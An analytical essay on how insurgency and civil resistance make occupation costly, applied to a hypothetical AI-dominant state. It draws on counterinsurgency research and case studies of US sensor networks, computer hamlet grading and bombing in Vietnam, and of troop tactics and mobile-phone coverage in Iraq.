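# Insurgency and popular resistance as costs imposed on an AI-dominant occupier

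## How resistance makes an occupation expensive

An occupation is control of a territory and its people by an outside power that the people did not choose. People under occupation have resisted in two main ways. Insurgency is protracted armed struggle by a weaker group that hides among the population and aims to exhaust or replace those in control. Civil resistance is unarmed collective action such as strikes, boycotts, mass protest and refusal to work for the authorities. Both can make a territory cost more to hold than it is worth, which is a large part of why some very strong states have withdrawn. The United States left Vietnam in 1973, Iraq in 2011 and Afghanistan in 2021, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989, although the resistance did not destroy the foreign army in the field in any of these wars.

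Armies and police forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch populations, choose targets and run machines that do some of a soldier's work. Some writers on AI also consider an AI-dominant power, a state so far ahead in AI, and in the weapons and industry built on it, that no rival can defeat it in open war. No state holds that position today. If one did, no allied army could free the countries it occupied, and the cost of ruling an unwilling population would be one of the few things left to restrain it. The strength of that restraint depends on what the cost consists of and how much of it machines could remove.

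### How the weaker side raises the cost

The political scientist Andrew Mack gave the classic account in "Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars" (1975). A great power fighting far from home does not risk its own survival, so its government cannot easily call up the whole nation or spend without limit. For the insurgents the war is total, because their survival is at stake. Mack concluded that the great power loses when its political will gives out. The insurgents can win without beating its army if they survive and keep inflicting casualties and financial costs until domestic opposition forces the great power to withdraw.

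Guard duty is the first expense of an occupation. Insurgents choose which bridge, police post or pipeline to attack and when, so the occupier, who does not know their choice, has to guard all of them. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the US research institute RAND, argued in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), which planners still cite, that the force an outside power needs therefore grows with the number of inhabitants and has very little to do with the number of guerrillas. Troops who are not standing guard spend much of their time searching for fighters, who wear no uniform and live among civilians.

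Resistance also reduces what the occupier gains from the territory. Saboteurs cut power lines, and farmers and firms hide what they produce. Every occupier relies on local people to collect taxes, run the railways and police the streets. These people can stay at home, refuse orders or change sides, as many civil servants and some soldiers did in Myanmar after the 2021 coup. The occupier must then bring in replacements or leave the work undone.

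*Approaches to Modeling Insurgency* (Kott and Skarin, 2016) describes a model of the Irish War of Independence with two loops that build over time. In one, British coercion interferes with daily life, resentment grows, more people join the insurgents, attacks increase and the British respond with more coercion. In the other, the same attacks make the British public weary of the war and lead it to press the government to bring the troops home. Some evidence from Iraq suggests that insurgents deliberately try to drive the second loop. Kott and Skarin report work by Radha Iyengar and Jonathan Monten, who compared Iraqi areas with better and worse access to news of US opinion and found that attacks rose just after spikes in US media reports of anti-war feeling. The insurgents may only have brought forward attacks they would have made anyway, so the finding is better evidence about their timing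 than about their strength.

Patience is the insurgent's main asset, and Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, warns that insurgencies often fail because of impatience. A foreign state that gives insurgents arms, money or refuge can help them hold out for decades.

Mack explains why a strong state might give up, but does less to explain why so many do not. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. If both seek battle, the strong side's extra resources are decisive, usually soon. If the weak side refuses battle while the strong side keeps seeking it, those resources matter much less, the war drags on, and the political pressure that Mack described has time to build. In a later book of the same title, Arreguín-Toft claims that this holds whatever the weapons technology. If he is right, AI would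 not settle the matter either. His data end in the twentieth century, though, and the publisher's main example, which contrasted the quick US victory in Afghanistan with the Soviet defeat there, turned into a twenty-year war that the Taliban won.

### The identification problem

Most of these costs arise because the occupier cannot tell insurgents from the civilians they live among. Stathis Kalyvas built much of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) on this identification problem. He distinguished selective violence, which targets individuals for what they did, from indiscriminate violence, which falls on people for where they live or who they are. Selective violence deters because a villager who gives the insurgents no help can expect the army to leave him alone. When violence is indiscriminate, he cannot expect that, and joining the insurgents may look safer than staying out of the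 fight.

Kalyvas argues that armies burn villages anyway because they lack the names that selective violence requires. Those names come from neighbours, who will denounce someone only where they trust the army to protect them from revenge. An army therefore gets many denunciations where it is already dominant and very few where control is evenly contested, which is where it needs them most. Kalyvas checked this against 1940s village records from the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, and the pattern broadly held. Surveillance software matters so much to the argument because it might supply names without any neighbour having to risk revenge.

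Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter turned the same idea into an economic theory in "Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?" (2011). In their model, rebels choose how much violence to use, the government chooses a mix of public services and force, and civilians decide whether to tell the government what they know. Civilians share information if life under the government looks enough better than life under the rebels to outweigh the danger of reprisal. On this view, a new clinic or water main reduces attacks because it encourages civilians to inform. The three compared reconstruction spending with attacks across Iraq's districts and found that spending reduced violence from 2007, when the United States sent extra troops. They did not find this for earlier years, so spending seems to have worked only with soldiers nearby who could protect informants. The model also implies that civilians can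 do an occupier considerable harm by withholding information.

Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress (2011), in *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts*, put the difficulty into equations. They adapted Lanchester theory, which describes combat through the rates at which two forces wear each other down. In their version, the rate at which an attacker gains ground is a constant times the size of the attacking force times the size of the defending one. A small group spread through a population offers few targets, so even a very large army makes slow progress against it. The initial sizes of the two forces turn out not to affect the final outcome. A side wins outright only if

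f / h < S / (1 − S)

where S is the share of the population that supports it, h is its own fighting effectiveness in hostile districts, and f is the enemy's effectiveness in those same districts. Suppose that a fifth of the population backs the occupier. The right-hand side is then 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and the occupier's forces have to be more than four times as effective in hostile districts as the insurgents who live there. With a tenth of the population, the factor is nine.

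An extension of the model gives the opposite result. Atkinson and his co-authors add an outside force that suffers almost no losses, with NATO's aircraft over Libya in mind. Insurgents can then no longer win, and if the new force is strong enough in hostile districts, the side it backs wins no matter how unpopular that side is. Armed robots are meant to give an occupier roughly this advantage. However, this version of the model assumes that loyalties never shift, even under bombardment, and the researchers had no data to fit the equations to. Their forecasts were mixed at best. In June 2011 they thought a long stalemate was the most likely outcome in Libya, but the rebels took Tripoli that August.

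*The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) drops the assumption that bombardment does not affect loyalties. In its model, civilian harm feeds recruitment, and under some conditions a government that increases its firepower loses the war because of it. The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve that links harm to recruits. If recruitment climbs with the damage and then levels off, more firepower can backfire. The paper also allows a curve that rises and then falls, as the population becomes too frightened or too cut off from the insurgents to help them. It cites Guatemala and El Salvador as places where brutality had that effect. The paper is theoretical and does not measure these effects, but it is a useful corrective to the view that terror always backfires.

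### The occupier's ledger

An occupier's position in any one year comes down to a short sum:

Net gain = V − (T × c) − S − P

V is the value of holding the territory that year, whether in taxes, minerals, a military position or keeping a rival out. Strikes and refusal to work reduce V. T is the number of troops and police the occupier supplies, and c is the cost of keeping one of them there for a year. S is now the loss from sabotage, and P is the political cost at home and abroad. P has no market price, but in Mack's account it is what ends the war. Governments sometimes stay at a loss for years, usually because they also count the humiliation of leaving as a cost.

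To fill in T, planners use the force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. Quinlivan collected these cases:

| Case | Security forces | Population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission in Cambodia | 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Punjab, Indian campaign against Sikh militants | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, US intervention, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
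| Malaya, British campaign, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

For comparison, the United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in ordinary times. The US constabulary that policed occupied Germany after 1945 faced no insurgency and had about the same ratio.

At 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents, holding a country of 30 million people takes a force of 600,000. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2003 that the United States could keep between 67,000 and 106,000 troops in Iraq indefinitely for $14 billion to $19 billion a year, or roughly $180,000 to $210,000 per soldier. At that rate, a force of 600,000 would cost $108 billion to $126 billion a year. If the country produced $4,000 per person, its annual output would be $120 billion, so the occupier would have to seize about all of it just to pay for its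 troops. The estimate per soldier is probably too low. White House officials used a figure of about $1 million for each soldier in Afghanistan in 2009, which would raise the annual bill to $600 billion.

The number of available soldiers may be a tighter limit than money. The garrison is nearly six times the largest force that the budget office thought the United States could sustain, even using every active and reserve ground combat unit. Quinlivan calculated that with a third of an army deployed on six-month tours, each soldier gets 12 months between deployments. At that rate, keeping 600,000 soldiers in the field requires an army of 1.8 million. The entire active US military, including sailors and pilots, has about 1.3 million people.

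Real occupiers avoid much of this cost by recruiting locally, and Quinlivan's ratios count local forces. In Malaya, police and special constables made up nearly two-thirds of the total. If the occupier of the imaginary country finds 400,000 local recruits, it needs only 200,000 of its own troops, at $36 billion to $42 billion a year (plus local wages, which are lower). But if half of those recruits then walk off the job, even without any violence, the occupier must replace them with another 200,000 of its own soldiers, which doubles its own bill.

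### Whether 20 per 1,000 means anything

The worked example relies on a standard of 20 per 1,000, and the evidence for it is uncertain. In 1995 Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and described large forces as necessary but never as sufficient for success. By 2003 he was writing more firmly that successful strategies "have required" 20 per 1,000 or more, in an essay quoted by the foreign-policy weblog OxBlog (2003) during the first months of the Iraq occupation. McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army historical study of seven past operations, traced the standard to some questionable assumptions.

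Jeffrey Friedman ran the broadest test of the 20-per-1,000 threshold in "Manpower and Counterinsurgency" (2011), using data on 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found no ratio, including 20 per 1,000, at which success became much more common. Campaigns with more troops per inhabitant succeeded somewhat more often, but results at similar ratios varied so much that force size alone predicted little. The data may understate the effect of more troops, because governments tend to send the most troops to the wars that are going worst.

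The Dupuy Institute, a US group that compiles data on past wars, got a stronger result by comparing government forces with the number of insurgents. Among the 83 conflicts it studied since the Second World War, governments that outnumbered insurgents by more than ten to one nearly always won. This is hard to reconcile with Quinlivan's claim that the number of guerrillas hardly matters. But causation could easily run the other way, since a government that is winning faces fewer insurgents every year, which raises its ratio. The figure is also of limited use to a planner, because an occupier does not know how many insurgents there are.

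The 600,000 is best read as one point on a range, with the odds of success probably improving gradually as the force grows. At the Punjab ratio of 5.7 per 1,000, the same country would take about 171,000 troops and police, and the odds would probably be worse, though nobody can say with confidence by how much. Harsh methods do not obviously reduce the force needed. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, which builds on Quinlivan's work, finds that foreign armies that rely on coercion have needed more troops per inhabitant than those that try to win people over. Because there is no threshold, an occupier that replaces soldiers with AI-run machines starts saving with the first replacement, and each further one makes the occupation a little cheaper.

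### How often insurgents win

Guerrillas win less often than many people think after Vietnam and Afghanistan. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki examined 89 insurgencies in RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010). Governments won 28, insurgents won 26, 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 had not finished. Insurgents therefore won outright in about 36 per cent of the 73 concluded cases. Even that overstates their success, because a list of insurgencies leaves out movements that never grew large enough for anyone to record. Metz points out that most insurgencies never take root or reach their objectives, and that people take up arms partly because "the myth of the guerrilla" leads them to overestimate their chances.

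Weaker sides have won a growing share of wars against stronger opponents. In Arreguín-Toft's count, reproduced in the French Ministry of Defence's reading note on *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), the strong side won 88.2 per cent of wars between unequal opponents in 1800–1849, 79.5 per cent in 1850–1899, 65.1 per cent in 1900–1949 and 48.8 per cent in 1950–1999. The last figure is famous because it means that the weak won a majority, but they won only 22 of 43 wars, and a different verdict on one war would reverse the majority. Over the two centuries the strong side won 141 of 198 wars.

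Neither count separates foreign occupiers from governments fighting on their own soil. Those governments cannot withdraw as an occupier can, so the averages may understate the effect of resistance on occupiers. RAND's *The Value and Limitations of Minimalist Stabilization Efforts* rates large foreign interventions as more likely than small ones to avoid defeat, but still calls their odds daunting enough to make them a last resort. An occupier can also win and regret what winning required. Britain kept around 32,000 soldiers and police in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years to secure 1.6 million people. A government weighing an invasion would have to consider a commitment on that scale even if it felt sure of winning.

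### The costs that AI is meant to cut

Surveillance (cameras, phone tracking, face recognition and software that links the records) is meant to solve the identification problem. If it produces correct names without informants, the occupier needs fewer soldiers for searches and can rely more on selective violence, which creates fewer recruits. Software that recommends targets reduces the work needed to arrest or attack someone once they are named, so a small staff can act against many more people. Its effect on recruitment and political cost could go either way, depending on how often it is wrong and how many bystanders die when it is right. Robots act directly on T × c, and also on P, because no soldier dies when a machine is destroyed. But none of these technologies makes an unwilling population work or pay taxes, so strikes and refusal would still reduce V unless machines could do that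 work as well.

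## Sensors, computer scores and bombing in Vietnam

The United States tried to cut these costs with computers in Vietnam more than fifty years ago. Its aircraft dropped sensors along jungle roads that its soldiers could not hold, and its advisers fed questionnaires into a mainframe that graded the security of thousands of villages. As with today's software, the aim was to find a hidden enemy with fewer soldiers.

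The war grew out of the Geneva Accords of 1954, which temporarily divided newly independent Vietnam between a communist north and a south that the United States came to back. The Viet Cong, a communist-led guerrilla movement, fought the southern government with northern help. President Lyndon Johnson sent about 200,000 troops in 1965, and the US force peaked at over half a million in 1969. South Vietnam had roughly 17 million people, so the peak force amounted to about 30 US soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, not counting the South Vietnamese army and militia. The war is therefore a problem for the view that 20 per 1,000 is enough. The United States was not formally an occupier, since it fought beside a local government, but many Vietnamese saw that government and its backers as the successors of French colonial rule.

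### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. The easiest place to hit those supplies was near Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, but the White House seldom allowed strikes there because it feared a wider war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005). Laos was officially neutral, which ruled out sending large numbers of US ground troops to block the trail.

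Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, decided in 1966 that bombing the North was not stopping the traffic. He asked the Jasons, university scientists who advised the Pentagon, to study a barrier of mines and sensors instead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), almost every senior commander opposed the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that clearing and securing the ground would take six or seven divisions. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, objected that no fence works without soldiers to fire on the people crossing it. McNamara went ahead anyway, at an estimated cost of $1 billion for the whole barrier. The military never completed the section across Vietnam, partly because commanders diverted its sensors to defend the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh. The section in Laos, code-named Igloo White, began operating in late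 1967.

Under Igloo White, aircraft planted some 20,000 sensors along the trail. Most of them detected sound or ground vibrations. Crews dropped them in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive, and replaced them every few weeks when the batteries ran down. The signals were too weak to travel far, so relay aircraft circled overhead day and night and passed them to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where about 400 Air Force personnel worked with two of the most powerful IBM mainframes then available. The computers held maps of the trail and the position of each sensor. When a convoy set off one sensor after another, analysts could work out its speed and direction and predict where it would be when the bombers arrived. Aircraft sometimes attacked within five minutes.

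The analysts never saw the trucks, so pilots bombed the zone where the trucks were expected to be. Wind, thunder and frogs caused false alarms. North Vietnamese soldiers caused more by driving animals along the trail, and they hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse sensors that detected human sweat and urine. Road crews built one or two miles of new road a day at the height of the bombing, and some routes had no sensors.

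The Air Force measured its success in trucks destroyed or damaged, and its figures rose steeply. Staff of a Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that most US officials discounted these claims by about 30 per cent. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 per cent.

| Dry season | Air Force claim | Less 30 per cent | Less 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
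| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The Senate staff also noted that the claim for the latest year far exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed North Vietnam had. The critics were guessing too, and the 75 per cent discount was arbitrary. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported from its allies, so they could be true but remain unproven.

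Paul Edwards, a historian of computing, put the running cost of Igloo White at close to $1 billion a year in *The Closed World* (1996). Divided among all the trucks claimed in 1970–71, that comes to $50,000 a truck, or $200,000 after the CIA's discount. Both figures are too low because they credit the sensors with every truck, while the most effective truck-killer, the AC-130 gunship, found most of its targets with its own instruments.

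Whether enough supplies got through mattered more than the number of trucks hit. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history, concludes that the campaign only inconvenienced the enemy. He blames the jungle cover, the limits of the equipment, poor knowledge of the trail, and the resilience of the North Vietnamese, who also controlled the pace of the fighting. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail without setting off an alarm and joined a major invasion of the South. The invasion came only after most US troops had left, but that timing does not show that Igloo White's bombing delayed it.

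### How a computer graded the villages

Inside South Vietnam, the harder problem was knowing which villages supported the Viet Cong. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam launched the Hamlet Evaluation System, a database of the country's hamlets, the small settlements that made up a village. The system was highly controversial even then (Feichtinger 2022, *Computing Counterinsurgency*). US advisers in each district used their own judgement to grade hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective method.

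Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed that method from documents and surviving computer tapes. From July 1969, advisers and South Vietnamese officials answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about each hamlet. The questions covered security, such as whether a guerrilla squad was active, but also whether the local government collected taxes, whether children could reach a primary school, and how many households had a motor vehicle. Advisers collected no answers in the roughly 3 per cent of cases where the Viet Cong controlled the hamlet.

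The accuracy of the answers depended on the quality of the interviews. Warnock (2019), in *Bill Warnock’s War Story # 6*, remembers travelling by sampan in 1972 to interview village chiefs from a printout of 3,600 questions, probably the same list repeated for many hamlets. He did not speak the language well and wondered how accurate the replies were. This is one man's memory, but other advisers also described hurried work.

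The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and calculated a score for each group in three steps:

1. It began by treating all five grades as equally likely.
2. It used Bayes's rule to revise those odds after each answer, with a table of how often hamlets of each grade would give that answer.
3. It gave an A five points, a B four and so on down to one for an E, worked out the average weighted by the revised odds, and rounded it to a whole number.

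Suppose, with invented figures, that officers expected to find an active guerrilla squad in 5 per cent of A hamlets, 10 per cent of Bs, 30 per cent of Cs, 60 per cent of Ds and 80 per cent of Es. After a report of such a squad, the chance that the hamlet is an E rises from 20 per cent to 0.80 / (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.80), or about 43 per cent. The weighted average of the grades, counting E as 1 and A as 5, is 1.92, which rounds to 2, a D. The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade for the hamlet.

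The method looked more objective than it was. The real tables came from a survey of field officers, who were told they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor." Their estimates varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Large changes in the score reflected real changes in security, according to Dell and Querubin, but the exact cutoff between two grades was nearly arbitrary.

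Air Force planners saw only a hamlet's final grade. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to fresh intelligence. Corps commanders planned most of them in advance to fill a quota, and as the air war grew they cut back the questions a planner had to answer before sending an aircraft. Planners also considered the position of friendly troops, enemy movements and regional goals, and the hamlet grade worked as a tie-breaker. A hamlet that barely earned an A had about a 5 per cent chance of coming under fire in a given month, compared with about 10 per cent for one that just missed an A.

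### What the bombing did to the villages

It is usually hard to tell whether bombing creates insurgents, because air forces bomb places where insurgents are already strong. The rounding of hamlets' computer scores made a fairer comparison possible. A score of 4.4999 became a 4 and 4.5001 became a 5, so two hamlets with almost identical answers could receive different grades. Nobody in the field could manipulate the grades, since the computer never printed the unrounded scores and the tables were secret. Dell and Querubin recalculated those scores and compared hamlets just below each rounding threshold with hamlets just above it.

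In the quarter after grading, hamlets just below a line came under air or artillery fire near their homes in 5.4 percentage points more months, against an average of 28 per cent. Over the rest of the US war the gap was 4.4 points, against an average of 26 per cent. The effect of bombing is then

(gap in outcomes across the line) / (gap in bombing across the line)

The estimate for guerrilla squads implies a gap in outcomes of about 4.5 points. Dividing by 4.4 gives 1.02, and multiplying by the average 26 per cent gives a rise of about 27 points for a hamlet that went from no bombing to the average amount. Dell and Querubin calculated the same change for other outcomes:

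| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| Children can reach a primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

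The rise in guerrilla squads is the most informative result because their members were part-time fighters from the village itself. Bombing had created or revived local insurgency, not just displaced outside units. Dell and Querubin found no significant fall in hamlet populations, although strategists had hoped that bombing would drive peasants into cities, where the government could control them more easily. Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely.

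Dell and Querubin think that anger at the killing of civilians was the main cause, since the economic damage was weaker and slower to appear. Their evidence for this explanation comes mostly from interviews and memoirs. The evidence that bombing itself caused the change is much stronger. Hamlets on either side of a cutoff between grades were similar beforehand, and the grade had no detectable direct effect on where ground troops went. During a 1969 trial, planners did not receive the computer's grades, and low grades had no effect on later bombing.

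Most of the outcomes came from the same questionnaires as the grades, so advisers could have distorted their answers to justify air strikes. However, military records and opinion surveys showed effects in the same direction, and the results looked similar in the year after the Americans left, when South Vietnamese officials collected the answers alone.

The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. The standard error on the guerrilla-squad result allows for anything from about 5 to 49 points. The method also measures only strikes that happened because a hamlet fell on the wrong side of a cutoff between grades. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the results don't show the effects of well-informed strikes. About four-fifths of the hamlets were near the cutoffs between A and B or between B and C, so the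 government was already fairly strong in most of them. The result also does not hold everywhere, since the political scientist Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell in Chechen villages after Russian artillery shelled them.

The study is therefore best read as a test of what happens when an air force can strike many more places than it has good information about. Software that speeds up targeting could recreate that situation if intelligence does not improve as fast.

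### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compared two ways of fighting on the ground. The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the Army commanded the region next to it. The Army relied on large raids and heavy fire. The Marines put small units in villages to work with local militia, and they built schools and provided medical care. The military historian Austin Long looked at some districts where the Army took over from the Marines in 1967. He found that 88 per cent of the Army's artillery rounds there went on harassment fire with no specific target, and that refugees appeared five times faster than before.

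Dell and Querubin looked at 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary between the two regions. On the Marine side, the chance of an armed Viet Cong presence was 56 percentage points lower, and the chance of a Viet Cong attack was 48 points lower. Schooling and health care were also better. Both security estimates are larger than the averages for the whole sample, which were about a third, so the exact figures deserve little weight. There was no significant difference in the Viet Cong's political organisation or in troop deaths. In surveys, people in the Marine region were 38 points more likely to call the US presence beneficial, but only 13 surveyed hamlets were close to the boundary, so that comparison included places up to 100 kilometres away.

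This evidence is weaker than the bombing result because everything that differed between the two services changed at the same line. Viet Cong attacks had been about equally common on both sides of the line before the Marines arrived, and recruits to the two services had similar test scores. But Marine officers could spend a whole year in combat posts, while Army officers spent six months, which may have affected the results. The comparison also can't show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war. Still, the Marines' approach did better than the Army's, and it put troops next to the villagers who knew who the insurgents were, which is the opposite of the approach behind Igloo White.

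### Why the United States left

More than 58,000 Americans died in the war. The Vietnamese government estimated in 1995 that more than 3 million people had died between 1954 and 1975, including over 2 million civilians. A 2008 study in the *British Medical Journal* put the total at 3.8 million. The US Department of Defense estimates that the war cost taxpayers over $1 trillion, which must be in recent prices. US aircraft dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam.

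US troops won most of the large battles, but that could not create what Washington wanted, a non-communist state that could survive after they left. US planners hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the Viet Cong lost more people through death and defection than they recruited. The guerrillas could delay this point by choosing when to fight, and US firepower helped them recruit. Bombing also weakened the local governments that were supposed to take over. McNamara began urging Johnson to find a way out as early as 1966, but he kept his doubts about the war from the public.

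The political cost at home kept rising, as it does in Mack's account of small wars. In late 1967, officials promised progress, partly based on hamlet grades. In January 1968, the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked cities across the South in the Tet Offensive. They lost the battle, with very heavy casualties, but the scale of the attack made those promises hard to believe. Johnson announced in March that he would not run again, and by August a majority of Americans polled by Gallup said that sending troops had been a mistake.

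President Richard Nixon withdrew US troops in stages from 1969 and handed the ground war to the South Vietnamese. The bombing of the trail was meant to protect that withdrawal, so machines replaced some soldiers for a few years. But the South Vietnamese never took over the sensor network, and the network's last operations on the trail ended in 1972. The United States signed a peace agreement in January 1973 that left North Vietnamese troops in the South, and Congress soon barred further US military action.

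Saigon fell in April 1975 to North Vietnam's regular army, which had tanks and Soviet and Chinese support. Guerrillas had made the United States unwilling to continue the war, but they did not take the capital. An AI-dominant power could destroy an army like North Vietnam's, so the war is better evidence that resistance can wear down an outside power than that guerrillas can win alone.

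## Mobile phones, fingerprints and night raids in Iraq

The US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 brought down Saddam Hussein's government in three weeks. About 150,000 US soldiers then had to control some 25 million people, or 6 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, less than a third of the ratio Quinlivan had proposed. The occupation authority barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs and dissolved the Iraqi army, which left several hundred thousand men with military training and no salary. Most of the early insurgents were Sunni Arabs, the minority that had dominated Saddam's state. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, the jihadist group of the Jordanian Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, also bombed Shia civilians to try to start a sectarian war. The United States formally ended the occupation in June 2004 by handing sovereignty to an interim Iraqi government, but its troops stayed until December 2011.

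The US Army had excellent equipment for finding tanks but very few soldiers who spoke Arabic. It spent the next four years learning to identify its attackers.

### Why armies with more machines do worse

Armoured vehicles may have made that harder. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, compiled a dataset of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They included a war only if it killed at least 1,000 people in battle and the rebels fought as guerrillas. Before the First World War, great powers won nearly 81 per cent of their wars against insurgents. Afterwards they won 40 per cent, counting draws as failures. For weaker states the rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent, so the decline was not limited to great powers.

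Lyall and Wilson argue that modern armies cannot tell insurgents from civilians because of how they are supplied. A nineteenth-century army bought, requisitioned or stole its food nearby, so its soldiers had to learn who ran each village and who hated whom. A modern army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, and many of its soldiers drive or repair vehicles instead of walking the streets, so it learns little about the people around it.

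To test this, they ranked states by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before each war. Since 1918, states in the most mechanised quarter have had a 50 per cent lower expected chance of winning than those in the least mechanised quarter, other things being equal, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 per cent. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the rest won 41 of 103. Foreign occupiers were 59 per cent less likely to win than governments fighting at home. Mountains made no detectable difference, but insurgents with both a sanctuary abroad and an outside sponsor cut the state's chances by 87 per cent.

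The index counts the vehicles a state owned, not those it sent, and generals may send helicopters to wars that are already going badly. The result did hold when Lyall and Wilson compared wars within the same decade, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain it. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl 2023) found no link between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed between 1989 and 2016. That weakens the idea that poorly informed armies kill more bystanders, although it doesn't show which armies win.

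### Two divisions in northern Iraq

Lyall and Wilson also compared two neighbouring US divisions in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most mechanised unit in the Army, and the 101st Airborne Division was one of the least mechanised.

| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Population of its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
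| Patrols a day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th covers its whole task force of 35,000, so the real gap was wider. The 101st handed out the number of an anonymous tip line on its patrols and used the tips to raid particular houses. It received no tips in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by January. The 4th sent armoured columns through towns as a show of force and arrested nearly 10,000 people in ten months. The Army's inspector general concluded that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because soldiers could not tell who mattered. Some of the 4th's soldiers held relatives of wanted men as hostages.

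The 101st faced about five attacks a day, and the number fell over time. The 4th faced more attacks than any other US division, and they accelerated after the summer of 2003. A river divided the town of Sharqat between the two divisions, and the mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over both halves.

The comparison favours the 101st in ways that have little to do with vehicles. Wilson had been its chief planner, and much of the evidence comes from its own records. The 4th's area included Tikrit, Saddam's home region, while the 101st's included Kurds who had welcomed the invasion. Lyall and Wilson call the case study suggestive, not definitive. Later events in Mosul, the main city in the 101st's area, fit their argument better than the idea that one division was simply better than the other. A much smaller force replaced the 101st early in 2004. That November, insurgents overran the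 city's police stations and most of the police deserted. Iraqis had already begun giving soldiers less information towards the end of a unit's tour, because they did not trust the next unit to protect them.

Foot patrols also led to more deaths. The 101st lost more than twice as many soldiers as the 4th. A government that keeps its troops behind armour to avoid casualties gives up some of the information that might end the war. An occupier can escape this trade-off only if sensors and networks can supply the information that foot patrols did.

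### Phone towers and insurgent attacks

Mobile phones let Iraqis inform on insurgents without meeting a soldier. At the start of 2004, fewer than one in ten Iraqis lived in an area with mobile coverage. Five years later Zain, the largest operator, had more than 10 million subscribers. Phones also helped insurgents coordinate ambushes and set off bombs, and the insurgents evidently wanted the service. They attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and in 2005 they threatened companies for putting up masts too slowly.

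Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, matched Zain's records of 2,416 towers to US military reports of 168,730 attacks on coalition and Iraqi government targets. Their first test followed 63 districts month by month:

change in attacks next month = b × (towers added this month) + D + M

Attacks are measured per 100,000 inhabitants. D captures the trend in each district, and M captures whatever happened across Iraq that month. The estimate of b was −0.149, or −0.188 in a stricter version that allowed each province its own trend in every quarter. A typical increase was 1.8 towers, and the average district had about 327,000 people, so the stricter estimate implies 0.188 × 1.8 × 3.27, or 1.1 fewer attacks the following month, which is 10 per cent of the average. The effect faded after about two months.

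The second test compared attacks around each tower in the 120 days before and after engineers switched it on. Some towers brought a signal to new places, while others only added capacity where people already had one. If attacks fell only because companies chose places that were about to calm down, they should have fallen equally around both kinds. Attacks fell by 0.89 per fifteen days around towers where at least half the coverage was new, and by 0.22 around the others. The difference of 0.67 is the estimated effect of the new signal, about 40 per cent of the usual level of violence in such areas. A tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which is little by the standards of a war.

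In newly covered areas, bombings fell most clearly, while mortar attacks, which insurgents can launch from further away, rose slightly, as one would expect if insurgents were avoiding residents who might report them. Companies built fewer towers during the worst months of the war, but engineers told Shapiro and Weidmann that the timing depended mostly on disputes over land titles, not on fighting.

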